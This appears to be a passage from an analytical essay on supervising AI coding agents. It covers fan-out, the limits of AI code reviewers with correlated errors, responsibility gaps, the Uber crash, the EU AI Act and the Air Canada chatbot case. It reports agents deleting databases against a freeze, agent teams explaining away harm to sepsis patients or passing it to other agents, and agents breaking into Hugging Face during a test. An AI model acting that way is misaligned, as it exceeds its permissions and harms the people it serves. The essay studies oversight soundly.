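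A stronger reply to the objection is that people can limit an outcome without foreseeing its cause. At PocketOS, a token without permission to delete would have stopped the agent from deleting anything, whatever its reason, so nobody needed to predict that it would have trouble with its credentials. Even if a supervisor can't list everything an agent might do, she can usually write the much shorter list of what her firm must not lose.

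Such limits also hinder useful work. An agent that can't delete anything can't clear out a faulty batch and send it again, so the engineer would have to do that herself. She could instead let the agent delete records in the new database while the website still runs on the old one, since the old one still holds the originals.

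## How many agents can one person supervise, and can software share the work?

The migration engineer has supervised only one agent so far. If the firm also gives her agents for the supplier records, the invoices and the website, she has to divide her attention. While she deals with one agent, another that needs her may wait or carry on with a mistake. Researchers who studied teams of robots met this problem two decades earlier, and called the number of robots that one person can keep working at once "fan-out". The term applies equally well to software agents.

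### Fan-out

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) estimates fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise, from how long a robot can work unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable and how much attention it then needs. That attention includes the time a person takes to understand the problem.

fan-out = time unattended ÷ attention needed + 1

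Suppose each agent works for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention. While one agent works, its supervisor can give 4 minutes to each of five others, so she can supervise six. If each agent needs 10 minutes, she has time for only two others, and her fan-out is three.

Longer unattended work does not always help. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot moving at half speed can be left alone for longer without getting more done. A robot can also move quickly into a dead end and have to back out. Time spent on preparation counts as attention too. If a supervisor spends a day writing the specification and the agent then works alone for a day, her fan-out is two.

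In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood measured how many simulated robots one person could keep active in a maze. Eight people, each with 18 robots available, raced to find ten targets for cash prizes. They kept an average of 1.5 robots active when using the simplest kind, which stopped at any obstacle, 2.9 when the robots bounced off obstacles, and 5.1 when the robots planned a way round them. In a maze with fewer obstacles, the average for the planning robots rose to 9.1.

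All the robots had the same controls, so each should have needed about the same attention. Olsen and Wood calculated from the results that all three types did need similar amounts. But when they slowed the bouncing robots down, so that people could keep more of them active, the attention per robot rose by about 40%. They suspected that people needed extra time to watch the whole group and remember what each robot was doing. Adding agents may therefore increase the attention each one needs, which the simple formula does not account for.

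### Queues and lost awareness

The formula also assumes that a supervisor responds at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a drone waits while the supervisor is busy with another and the time it waits because she hasn't noticed that it needs attention.

fan-out = time unattended ÷ (attention needed + waiting time) + 1

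If an agent that needs 4 minutes of attention first waits 6 minutes, 2 in a queue and 4 because the supervisor hasn't noticed it, the estimated number of agents one person can supervise falls from six to three.

Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones on an attack mission. Dealing with a drone's problem took an average of 82 seconds. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in the queue for the operator's attention, and lost an average of 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed a problem. Including these delays lowered the estimates of fan-out, the number of drones one person can control, by 36% to 67%.

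The smallest drop came with the most automated version, in which the software armed and fired the weapons unless the person objected within 30 seconds. Another version predicted busy periods and suggested schedule changes, but its users became absorbed in improving the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. Cummings and Mitchell also meant their formula as an upper limit rather than a prediction. Still, the gap between 35 and 264 seconds suggests that helping people notice problems may matter more than helping them solve problems faster.

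A drone may fly into danger while nobody is watching it, but a coding agent that has stopped to ask a question usually does no harm while it waits. The greater risk is that an agent makes a mistake and carries on without asking.

### How many coding agents do people run?

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 Microsoft developers who regularly ran several coding agents at once. Eight of them usually ran three agents at a time. The developers' maximums ranged from three to eight, except for one who described sending small, separate problems to 20 agents in the cloud.

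Eleven of the 14 divided the work so that agents would not interfere with one another. One developer found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks in sequence would have. The fan-out formula leaves out this extra time because it treats the robots as independent.

Long and colleagues then built a dashboard that showed which agents were working, finished or waiting for an answer, along with a planning tool and a log. Sixteen developers worked on one set of six small tasks with these aids and another set without, for up to 20 minutes per set. With the aids, the average peak number of agents rose from 2.3 to 3.3, and developers completed 5.7 tasks instead of 4.2. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents.

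The experiment did not require anyone to review the code or merge it into a larger program, so it measured how many agents people could keep busy. The number whose work they could check may be much lower.

### Choosing what to read

Reading an agent's work can take up most of the attention time in the formula. Long and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure of about 3,200 words of output for one request. At 250 words a minute, that output takes about 13 minutes to read. If the agent worked for 20 minutes to produce it, a supervisor who read everything would have a fan-out of about 2.5.

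An engineer at Anthropic would need 424 hours to read a week's agent output, so a 40-hour week covers about 9% of it. Reading a random 9% gives a fair estimate of how often agents make mistakes, but it will probably miss any particular mistake. Suppose the agents make 1,000 changes a week and the engineer reads 90 of them. If only one change is faulty, she has a 91% chance of missing it. Even if all 90 are correct, around 30 of the 1,000 could plausibly be wrong.

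She can prevent more harm by reading the riskiest changes first. Suppose 1% of changes contain an error, which costs $10,000 in any of the 60 riskiest changes and $100 in any other. Without review, the average loss is $6,940 a week. If she recognises every error she reads, reading 90 random changes saves her firm about $625 a week on average, while reading the 60 riskiest and 30 others saves about $6,030.

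The ranking may be wrong, though. Merging duplicate records can look like routine tidying, and an engineer who had not thought about married couples might have put it near the bottom. She can guard against this by picking the other 30 changes at random. If they contain a serious error, she has reason to revise the ranking.

A supervisor can also let a system run and respond only to exceptions. *Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions* (Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues, 2002) describes how NASA tried this with software that controlled air and water recycling. In earlier tests, engineers had staffed the control room for two eight-hour shifts a day. For much of a 91-day test with four people in a sealed habitat, the software managed the transfer of oxygen and carbon dioxide. It typically needed six to eight hours of an engineer's time a week, plus six hours for each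 incineration of waste and three for each planting and harvest.

In a later year-long test of water recycling, one engineer at a time was on call and checked the system three or four times a day. These checks kept the engineers familiar with normal operation. The software had to store summaries of its actions and their results, because nobody had been watching when a problem began. People still had to step in at times, for instance when microbes clogged the water processor.

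Review by exception depends on measurements that reveal problems. NASA could measure gases and water, and the migration engineer can count customers after each batch. A contract summary has no comparable measurement, so the supervisor gets no alert when it omits something.

### Which agent needs attention first?

Exceptions help only if people notice the important ones. The developers Long and colleagues interviewed said errors and requests for clarification needed an immediate response, but these were the signals they missed most often. One developer would return to a session and find it stuck.

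Hochstein connects this problem with a well-known 2004 paper by Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues, *Ten challenges for making automation a "team player" in joint human-agent activity*. Two of the challenges are for an agent to model what the people it works with believe and do, and to infer from their behaviour what they are trying to achieve. Human colleagues do this constantly. Someone who sees that the engineer is on the phone to an angry customer will interrupt to say that the website is down, but not to ask what to call a column.

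Suppose three agents without this knowledge request help at almost the same time. Two requests are about names and formats, while the third comes from an agent that has left the website connected to neither database. If the three notifications look alike and she spends four minutes on each, the third agent may wait eight minutes while the firm takes no orders.

Agents can help a supervisor manage interruptions without knowing her full schedule. With each request, an agent could report whether it has stopped, what will happen if nobody answers, and how soon. Fixed rules in the software that runs the agents could then determine how to notify her. They would interrupt her at once if a website went down, but hold a question about a name until her next break. Letting each agent set the urgency of its own requests would be risky, because an agent that sees only its own task may rate every obstacle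 as urgent.

### Can one agent manage the others?

Park and colleagues found in Reddit discussions that developers also hand some of the supervision to agents. For example, a coordinating agent can divide a job among several others, follow their progress and report to an engineer, who then deals with one agent instead of nine. This seems to solve the problem of fan-out.

Sharing supervision with software solves the problem only if a team of agents is as careful as a single agent would be. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on tasks where a safety goal conflicted with a business goal. The study used five of Anthropic's Claude models. Each team had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model.

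In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445, so the agents had to compromise on either safety or cost.

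With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 with the other four. A firm therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

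Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Psychologists first studied it in bystanders at emergencies. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover harm, they were less likely to try to fix it. Some explained the harm away or treated it as another agent's job.

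Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Controlling for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it reduced the gap to 4 points. This is good evidence that these three behaviours explain most of the gap, although it relies on another language model's classification of the transcripts. The behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task.

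The researchers also tried several ways of making the teams safer:

| Change to the team | Result |
|---|---|
| A group chat for all the agents | Some improvement on sepsis with two models, but unreliable overall |
| Agents reviewing each other's work | Unreliable, even with instructions to look for safety problems |
| Telling every coder to take responsibility for safety | Did not close the sepsis gap |
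| A written safety specification from the project manager | Modest and inconsistent improvement |
| One coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file | Effective on sepsis with three of the five models, uneven with the others |
| A safety lead and a written specification together | The most reliable, though a gap of 8 points remained with one model in the news task |

Putting one agent in charge of safety often worked where making every agent responsible failed. The safety lead had a reason to test the whole program and permission to fix any faults. The specification seems to have worked differently, by making each agent more cautious about its own part.

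The two goals conflicted, so programs that caught fewer cases also cost less, and Srinivasan and colleagues chose the single agent's balance as the standard. The teams were therefore not simply less competent. All the agents were also Claude models, but a firm can still apply the lesson with little effort. If separate agents export the customer records, convert the dates and import the results, each may do its own part correctly while none checks that every customer arrived. The engineer can make one agent responsible for that check and let it correct the others' work. She should still run the final comparison herself.

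### How many errors do AI reviewers catch?

A reviewing model, which checks another agent's work for mistakes, could also increase fan-out. If it cut the attention each agent needs from ten minutes to four, the engineer could supervise six agents instead of three, provided she trusted the work it passed.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,800 code changes that had introduced bugs, all of which people later found and confirmed. The best reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before the change became part of the program, and 64.2% of those they found afterwards. The lower figure may better show how much a second check adds, because those bugs had already escaped the first. Neither figure covers bugs that nobody has found.

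Reviewers did worse on large, mixed changes and on bugs they could recognise only by connecting distant parts of a program. In *CR-Bench* (2026), four reviewing agents caught severe defects more often than minor ones, but all four missed every memory defect. Memory defects usually show up only when a program runs, so running the program is a better check for them than reading the code again.

Reviewers also flag correct work, and each false alarm takes up some of the attention they were supposed to save. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) estimated that asking the reviewer for an explanation and a fix, not just a verdict, leads it to flag about two more correct programs in a set of 100 where 10 have bugs. The extra false alarms may be worth it, since the explanation located the defect in nearly every buggy program that the reviewer flagged. But an engineer with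 1,000 changes a week could get about 20 more of them.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human inspection, and proposes requiring every change to be approved by several reviewers, possibly based on different models. It concedes that a model reviewing code may overlook the same kind of flaw it tends to produce when writing code. Using several reviewers therefore helps less if they often miss the same errors.

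### When reviewers miss the same errors

Suppose a week's work contains 100 errors and each of two reviewers misses 20% of them. The first misses 20 errors. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the second is just as likely to catch those 20 as any others, so only 4 errors (20% of 20) get past both. If both reviewers miss exactly the same errors, all 20 get through.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact formula for the cases in between. If the reviewers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

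share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

For two reviewers that each miss 20%, this comes to 4% + ρ × 16%:

| Correlation between misses | Errors missed by both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 20% |

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge whether fixed statements were true, and found an average correlation of 0.25 between the models' written answers. If two code reviewers' misses are correlated to the same extent, both will miss twice as many errors as they would if their misses were independent.

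Other tests also find a large overlap in models' errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, so better models may not be more independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

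Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate the overlap, because many models can pick the same tempting wrong answer. A code reviewer can be wrong in far more ways. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model had only 52.2% of their findings in common, so even a second review by the same model can produce new findings, though some may be false alarms.

Adding more reviewers soon brings little benefit if they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. Kohli estimated the equivalent number of independent votes by dividing the number of judges by 1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation. For nine judges, this is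 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, but nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all have been wrong together.

Estimates based on pairs of models may still be too optimistic for larger groups. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that, on open-ended mathematics and programming problems, all the models failed on the same problem several times more often than the correlations between pairs implied. When every model is wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can produce a correct one.

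To reduce shared misses, the engineer is generally better off choosing a more accurate reviewer than one from a different company. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of models using simple classifiers that judged statements from each model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one type of classifier, pairing different model families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. For two reviewers that each miss 20%, the same drop in correlation would reduce shared misses from 9.8% to 8.2%. Replacing one of them with a reviewer that misses 10% would reduce shared misses to 6.3%, even if the correlation stayed at 0.36.

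Reading only the changes on which reviewers disagree saves her a lot of time, but she will miss any mistakes the reviewers all make. Some of her random sample should therefore come from changes that every reviewer approved.

An automated test may be a better second check than another model. A script that compares customer numbers in the two databases can be wrong, but it can't be misled by a persuasive explanation, and it didn't learn from the same text as the agent. Suppose a set of such tests misses half of all errors and the reviewing model misses 20%. If their misses are independent, together they miss 10%, about the same as two models that each miss only 20% but whose misses have a correlation of 0.39.

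## Who answers for what a supervised system does?

Even good checks let some errors through. Suppose the script and the reviewing model both miss that the migration agent has merged a married couple into one customer record, and the website switches to the new database. When the husband cancels his contract, the firm's software also cancels his wife's, and she has to pay more for a new one elsewhere. She wants to know who is responsible, and her question could mean at least three different things.

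Causing harm means being part of the chain of events that led to it. The agent caused this harm, but so did the engineer's plan, which did not forbid merging, and perhaps a manager's deadline that left her no time to check more customers. Being answerable means owing the people affected an explanation and a response. An agent can produce text that looks like an explanation, but it can't owe anyone anything, so this duty falls to a person or an organisation. Being liable means that a court can punish someone or order them to pay. The wife's contract was with the firm, so the firm would probably have to compensate her even if all its staff had been careful.

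Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that some civil liability requires only a fairly simple causal link, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A firm may therefore owe compensation for something its agent did even though no individual deserves punishment.

### The responsibility gap

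In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. On this account, a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine has that control when the machine works as its manual describes. If a candle explodes instead of burning, its user could not have expected it, and the manufacturer is responsible. Sometimes nobody is responsible, as when a technician on Earth steers a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, with a 20-minute signal delay, and loses it in a hole. Society then bears the cost.

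Matthias then imagines a lift system that keeps adapting to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer supplied a suitable learning program but can't know what the lifts have learned since. The error also isn't a defect in the usual sense, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be responsible, and that society is unlikely to give up such machines.

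Responsibility depends largely on how precisely someone must foresee a harm. The manufacturer could predict that the lifts would sometimes strand somebody, even if it could not predict that they would strand this executive on this day, and it could have added a rule that no call waits longer than five minutes. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge because it guarantees nothing about a particular error. Yet people blame a driver who ignores worn brakes, although she could not know whom she would hit. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. This concession is important because it shifts responsibility from the error to the earlier decision to release the machine.

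Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together. If they are separate, the responsibility gap is narrower, because a legislature can make manufacturers pay for harm they did not control. There may still be harm for which nobody deserves blame.

Unlike the lifts, an agent's model usually doesn't learn during a job, but its supervisor is in much the same position as the lifts' manufacturer. The engineer could not predict the merge, but she could limit the damage from whatever the agent did. Baum and colleagues argue that a person who sets an agent to work must answer for its actions even when she is not at fault, because she could have taken precautions beforehand. They call this kind of responsibility strict moral answerability.

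Baum and colleagues also identify four points at which an agent's behaviour can depart from what its supervisor wants: specification, translation, compliance and inspection. Who has to explain a failure depends on which kind it is. The merge was largely a failure of specification, and the deletion of Lemkin's database was one of compliance. Lemkin had stated his freeze clearly, so Replit had more to explain than he did.

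### How blame reaches the nearest person

Making someone answerable even when they are not at fault can easily turn into blaming them. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame a human operator who had only limited control over an automated system. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside.

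One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. A misleading reading led operators to think there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and kept the reactor running. Less than two weeks after the accident, a newspaper blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission described systemic problems but also wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures".

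Rules can produce the same result, as the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board, shows. Under the certification standards that Elish describes, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the pilot's failure is the only malfunction under those standards. A software company could do the same with approval gates by defining its agent as safe whenever it asks first. If the engineer then approved a harmful command at her fiftieth prompt, the mistake would be hers by definition.

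Operators do not always get the blame. When the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the manufacturer was blamed. The technicians could detect the fault only from patients' reports of pain, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries had traced the cause. Elish infers that moral crumple zones tend to form straight after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated it properly.

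These cases show how blame can move towards an operator but not how often it does, and Elish studies public perceptions rather than court decisions. The operators at Three Mile Island did make the accident worse, but Elish argues that their mistakes were only part of the explanation and that people with more control over the plant received less attention.

### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted to describe the kind of control that would make blame fair. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36. Many governments and campaigners liked the phrase but had not agreed on a definition.

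Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that putting a person in the loop is not enough. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on affects the outcome without controlling it in any useful sense. They propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them, so its behaviour would change if they did. One of their examples is a program that seemed to distinguish photographs of wolves and huskies but was actually detecting the snow behind most of the wolves. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The migration agent's reliance on email addresses was a similar mistake.

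Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system meets two requirements. She must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. She must also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Each group meets one requirement but no one meets both, so the tracing condition fails and there is a responsibility gap.

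Tracing can also lead back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes but is responsible for choosing to drink before driving. Similarly, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that operators should check beforehand whether a system will let them do their duty, and that designers must not make this check unduly difficult.

Meeting both conditions does not make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it and is guilty for that reason. The conditions also do not specify whose reasons the system should respond to, or how reliably it should do so.

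### The Uber crash of 2018

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, and Uber employed a safety driver to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if it could no longer avoid a crash, even to reduce the impact, so hard braking was left to the driver.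 The driver had looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, about six seconds before impact. She looked up again about one second before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

The tracking condition clearly failed, because the car was slowing gently for a planned turn and not for the person in front of it.

Tracing is less straightforward. The driver had completed three weeks of training and had covered the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB ruled out a lack of experience or knowledge as a factor. She was therefore in a position to understand both the car's limits and her own responsibility. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want designers to find out whether people can, in practice, do the job they are given. Uber had made that job harder in several ways:

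- It had removed the second person who used to ride in each test car.
- The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two companies considered them incompatible. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, its braking avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.
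- A camera filmed the driver, but managers seldom looked at the recordings. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers before the crash.
- No manager worked solely on the safety of the tests. The head of operations had that duty along with others.

Uber's managers also had good reason to expect drivers to get distracted. In the eleven months to February 2018, their infrequent checks had caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones. The company expected its unfinished system to fail sometimes, so it paid people to watch it. The crash therefore does not fit Matthias's argument well, because people at Uber could foresee that both the car and the driver might miss something.

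The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen its force. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also cited the victim's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more weight on the company. IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) quotes him calling the actions of the system and the driver "symptoms of a deeper problem". By law, the NTSB does not assign fault or liability, and nobody can use its report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

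Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber with a crime. The driver was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of the victim's family within two weeks of the crash.

Before most of this happened, Elish expected self-driving cars to create moral crumple zones. This was partly right, because the only person convicted of a crime was the driver, who was nearest the crash. But she had more control than the word "scapegoat" implies, because she could have put the phone away and braked. Criminal law focuses on individuals who knew of a danger and could have prevented it. The driver fitted that description better than any one manager did, although the managers' separate decisions had each removed some protection.

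### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, has the best-known legal rules on human oversight. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, from deployers, who use it in their work. The main duties that concern supervision are these:

| Who | Duty | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | 14 |
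| Provider | Build in the automatic recording of events | 12 |
| Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | 26 |
| Deployer | Monitor the system as its instructions describe, and suspend its use if it presents a serious risk | 26 |
| Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | 26 |
| Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities | 73 |

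For oversight to be effective under Article 14, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system in a safe state. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

These duties cover only high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its intended use falls within one of eight listed areas, including employment, education, essential services and the administration of justice. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but one that copies customer records almost certainly would not.

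The duties do not apply yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 and legislators adopted in June 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that one of the main reasons for the postponement was a delay in the technical standards that companies need in order to comply.

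### Where the rules fit agents badly

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act covers agents in principle but was written for systems with a stable purpose and a clear boundary. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended use, yet the same general-purpose agent can sort both invoices and job applications. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 partly address this problem by treating a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if those materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

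Article 14 also assumes that a person can follow a system's actions in real time and can stop or reverse them. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt both assumptions for agents, which may act very fast and take irreversible steps. They also argue that a kill switch works only if someone has anticipated the events that should trigger it. This is true of an automatic trigger, but a person can press a stop button for a reason nobody foresaw. Their point about irreversible steps is stronger, since stopping the PocketOS agent after nine seconds would not have restored the database.

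Gardhouse and colleagues find another weakness in how the Act divides responsibilities. Providers must design for oversight and tell deployers how to carry it out, but they conclude that deployers need not follow through. That may be too pessimistic, because deployers must follow the provider's instructions, which could include the oversight measures. Gardhouse and colleagues reply that this general duty does not clearly cover complex arrangements, so whether deployers must carry out the measures may depend on how courts interpret the duty.

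Responsibility for agents is also spread among many companies, which Gardhouse and colleagues call the many-hands problem. In the PocketOS case, the Act has categories for Anthropic as model provider, Cursor as system provider and PocketOS as deployer. The supplier of a tool that an agent uses, such as Railway, is generally none of these, even though a delay there could have saved the data. (The high-risk duties would not have applied in any case, because hiring out cars is not on the list.)

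Knowledge is divided in the same way. A company that builds an agent on another company's model has to help people interpret the agent's output, but may know too little about the model to do so well. The model's developer can't foresee every tool and permission that others will give the model.

Regulators face similar difficulties, because much of the information they receive describes a system before it goes on the market, and an agent's risks change with its later uses. The EU's AI Office reportedly had 125 staff in late 2025 for all of its work. Individuals have no right to sue under the Act, although they may be able to sue under other laws. Gardhouse and colleagues recommend that regulators continuously monitor how agents behave and that one central body collect the information companies already report.

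### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green makes a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made by a computer alone, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all of these depend on people recognising and correcting an algorithm's errors, which, on the evidence, they mostly can't do.

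If he is right, such a policy may be harmful as well as ineffective. An agency can answer criticism of a faulty algorithm by saying that an official reviews every decision. This makes the algorithm seem acceptable without improving it. When a bad decision gets through, the agency and the supplier can blame the official who approved it, so the policy also creates the crumple zone that Elish describes.

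Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the public approved. This would put the burden of proof on the agency instead of the official at the end of the process.

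One reply is that human reviewers can do more than catch errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), list several other uses, including respecting the dignity of the person affected, slowing a process down, and giving the law someone to hold accountable. A citizen who has lost a benefit may reasonably want to speak to a person, even one who corrects few mistakes. But holding the reviewer accountable is what worries Green, and an agency that wants a reviewer for the sake of dignity should not present that reviewer as protection against errors.

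*Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Baum's co-author Johann Laux, starts from the premise that human overseers are unreliable. Laux borrows remedies such as limited mandates and decisions by more than one person from democratic government, which has long assumed that officials may fail. On this view, evidence that overseers are unreliable is a reason to surround them with better institutions. Laux differs from Green mainly in emphasis, since Green would also allow human oversight that is supported by evidence.

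The practical objections to Green's remedy seem more serious. Public review takes time, and a review panel may understand an algorithm no better than the official did. Private companies also have no electorate to consult each time they give an agent a new task. However, the first stage can work without the second. After the Uber crash, the NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for dealing with inattentive drivers, and that experts evaluate it before the state issued a testing permit. Similarly, a firm could measure how many planted errors a reviewer catches before counting her as a safeguard.

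### One decided case and one new one

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small case about a chatbot that gave information but took no actions. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Another page of the website said the airline did not give such reductions after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

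Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt, a customer. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia said this implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's answer had linked to the correct page. The tribunal did not blame Moffatt for relying on the answer, because it saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

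The decision does not bind other courts, and a false statement to a customer is simpler than a long series of actions by an agent. Still, the tribunal needed only to find that the company had put the chatbot on its website without enough care. It did not need to identify a responsible employee or understand how the chatbot had produced its answer.

California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, concerns much more autonomous systems, the agents that broke into Hugging Face that July during a test of their hacking abilities. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). No court has ruled on that allegation. If the case is decided on foreseeability, it could test the main weakness in Matthias's argument,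 because courts commonly ask whether someone should have expected that general kind of harm, not whether they could have predicted the exact event.

### What accountability requires in practice

A firm can settle much of this before anything goes wrong. It can start by naming an owner for each agent, someone who knows what the agent is for and what it can access, and who has agreed to answer for it. The owner need not be the supervisor. In the migration, the engineer directs the agent, but her department head decides how much time she has and whether the switch can wait. The department head is the better owner because the engineer can't answer for conditions she had no power to change.

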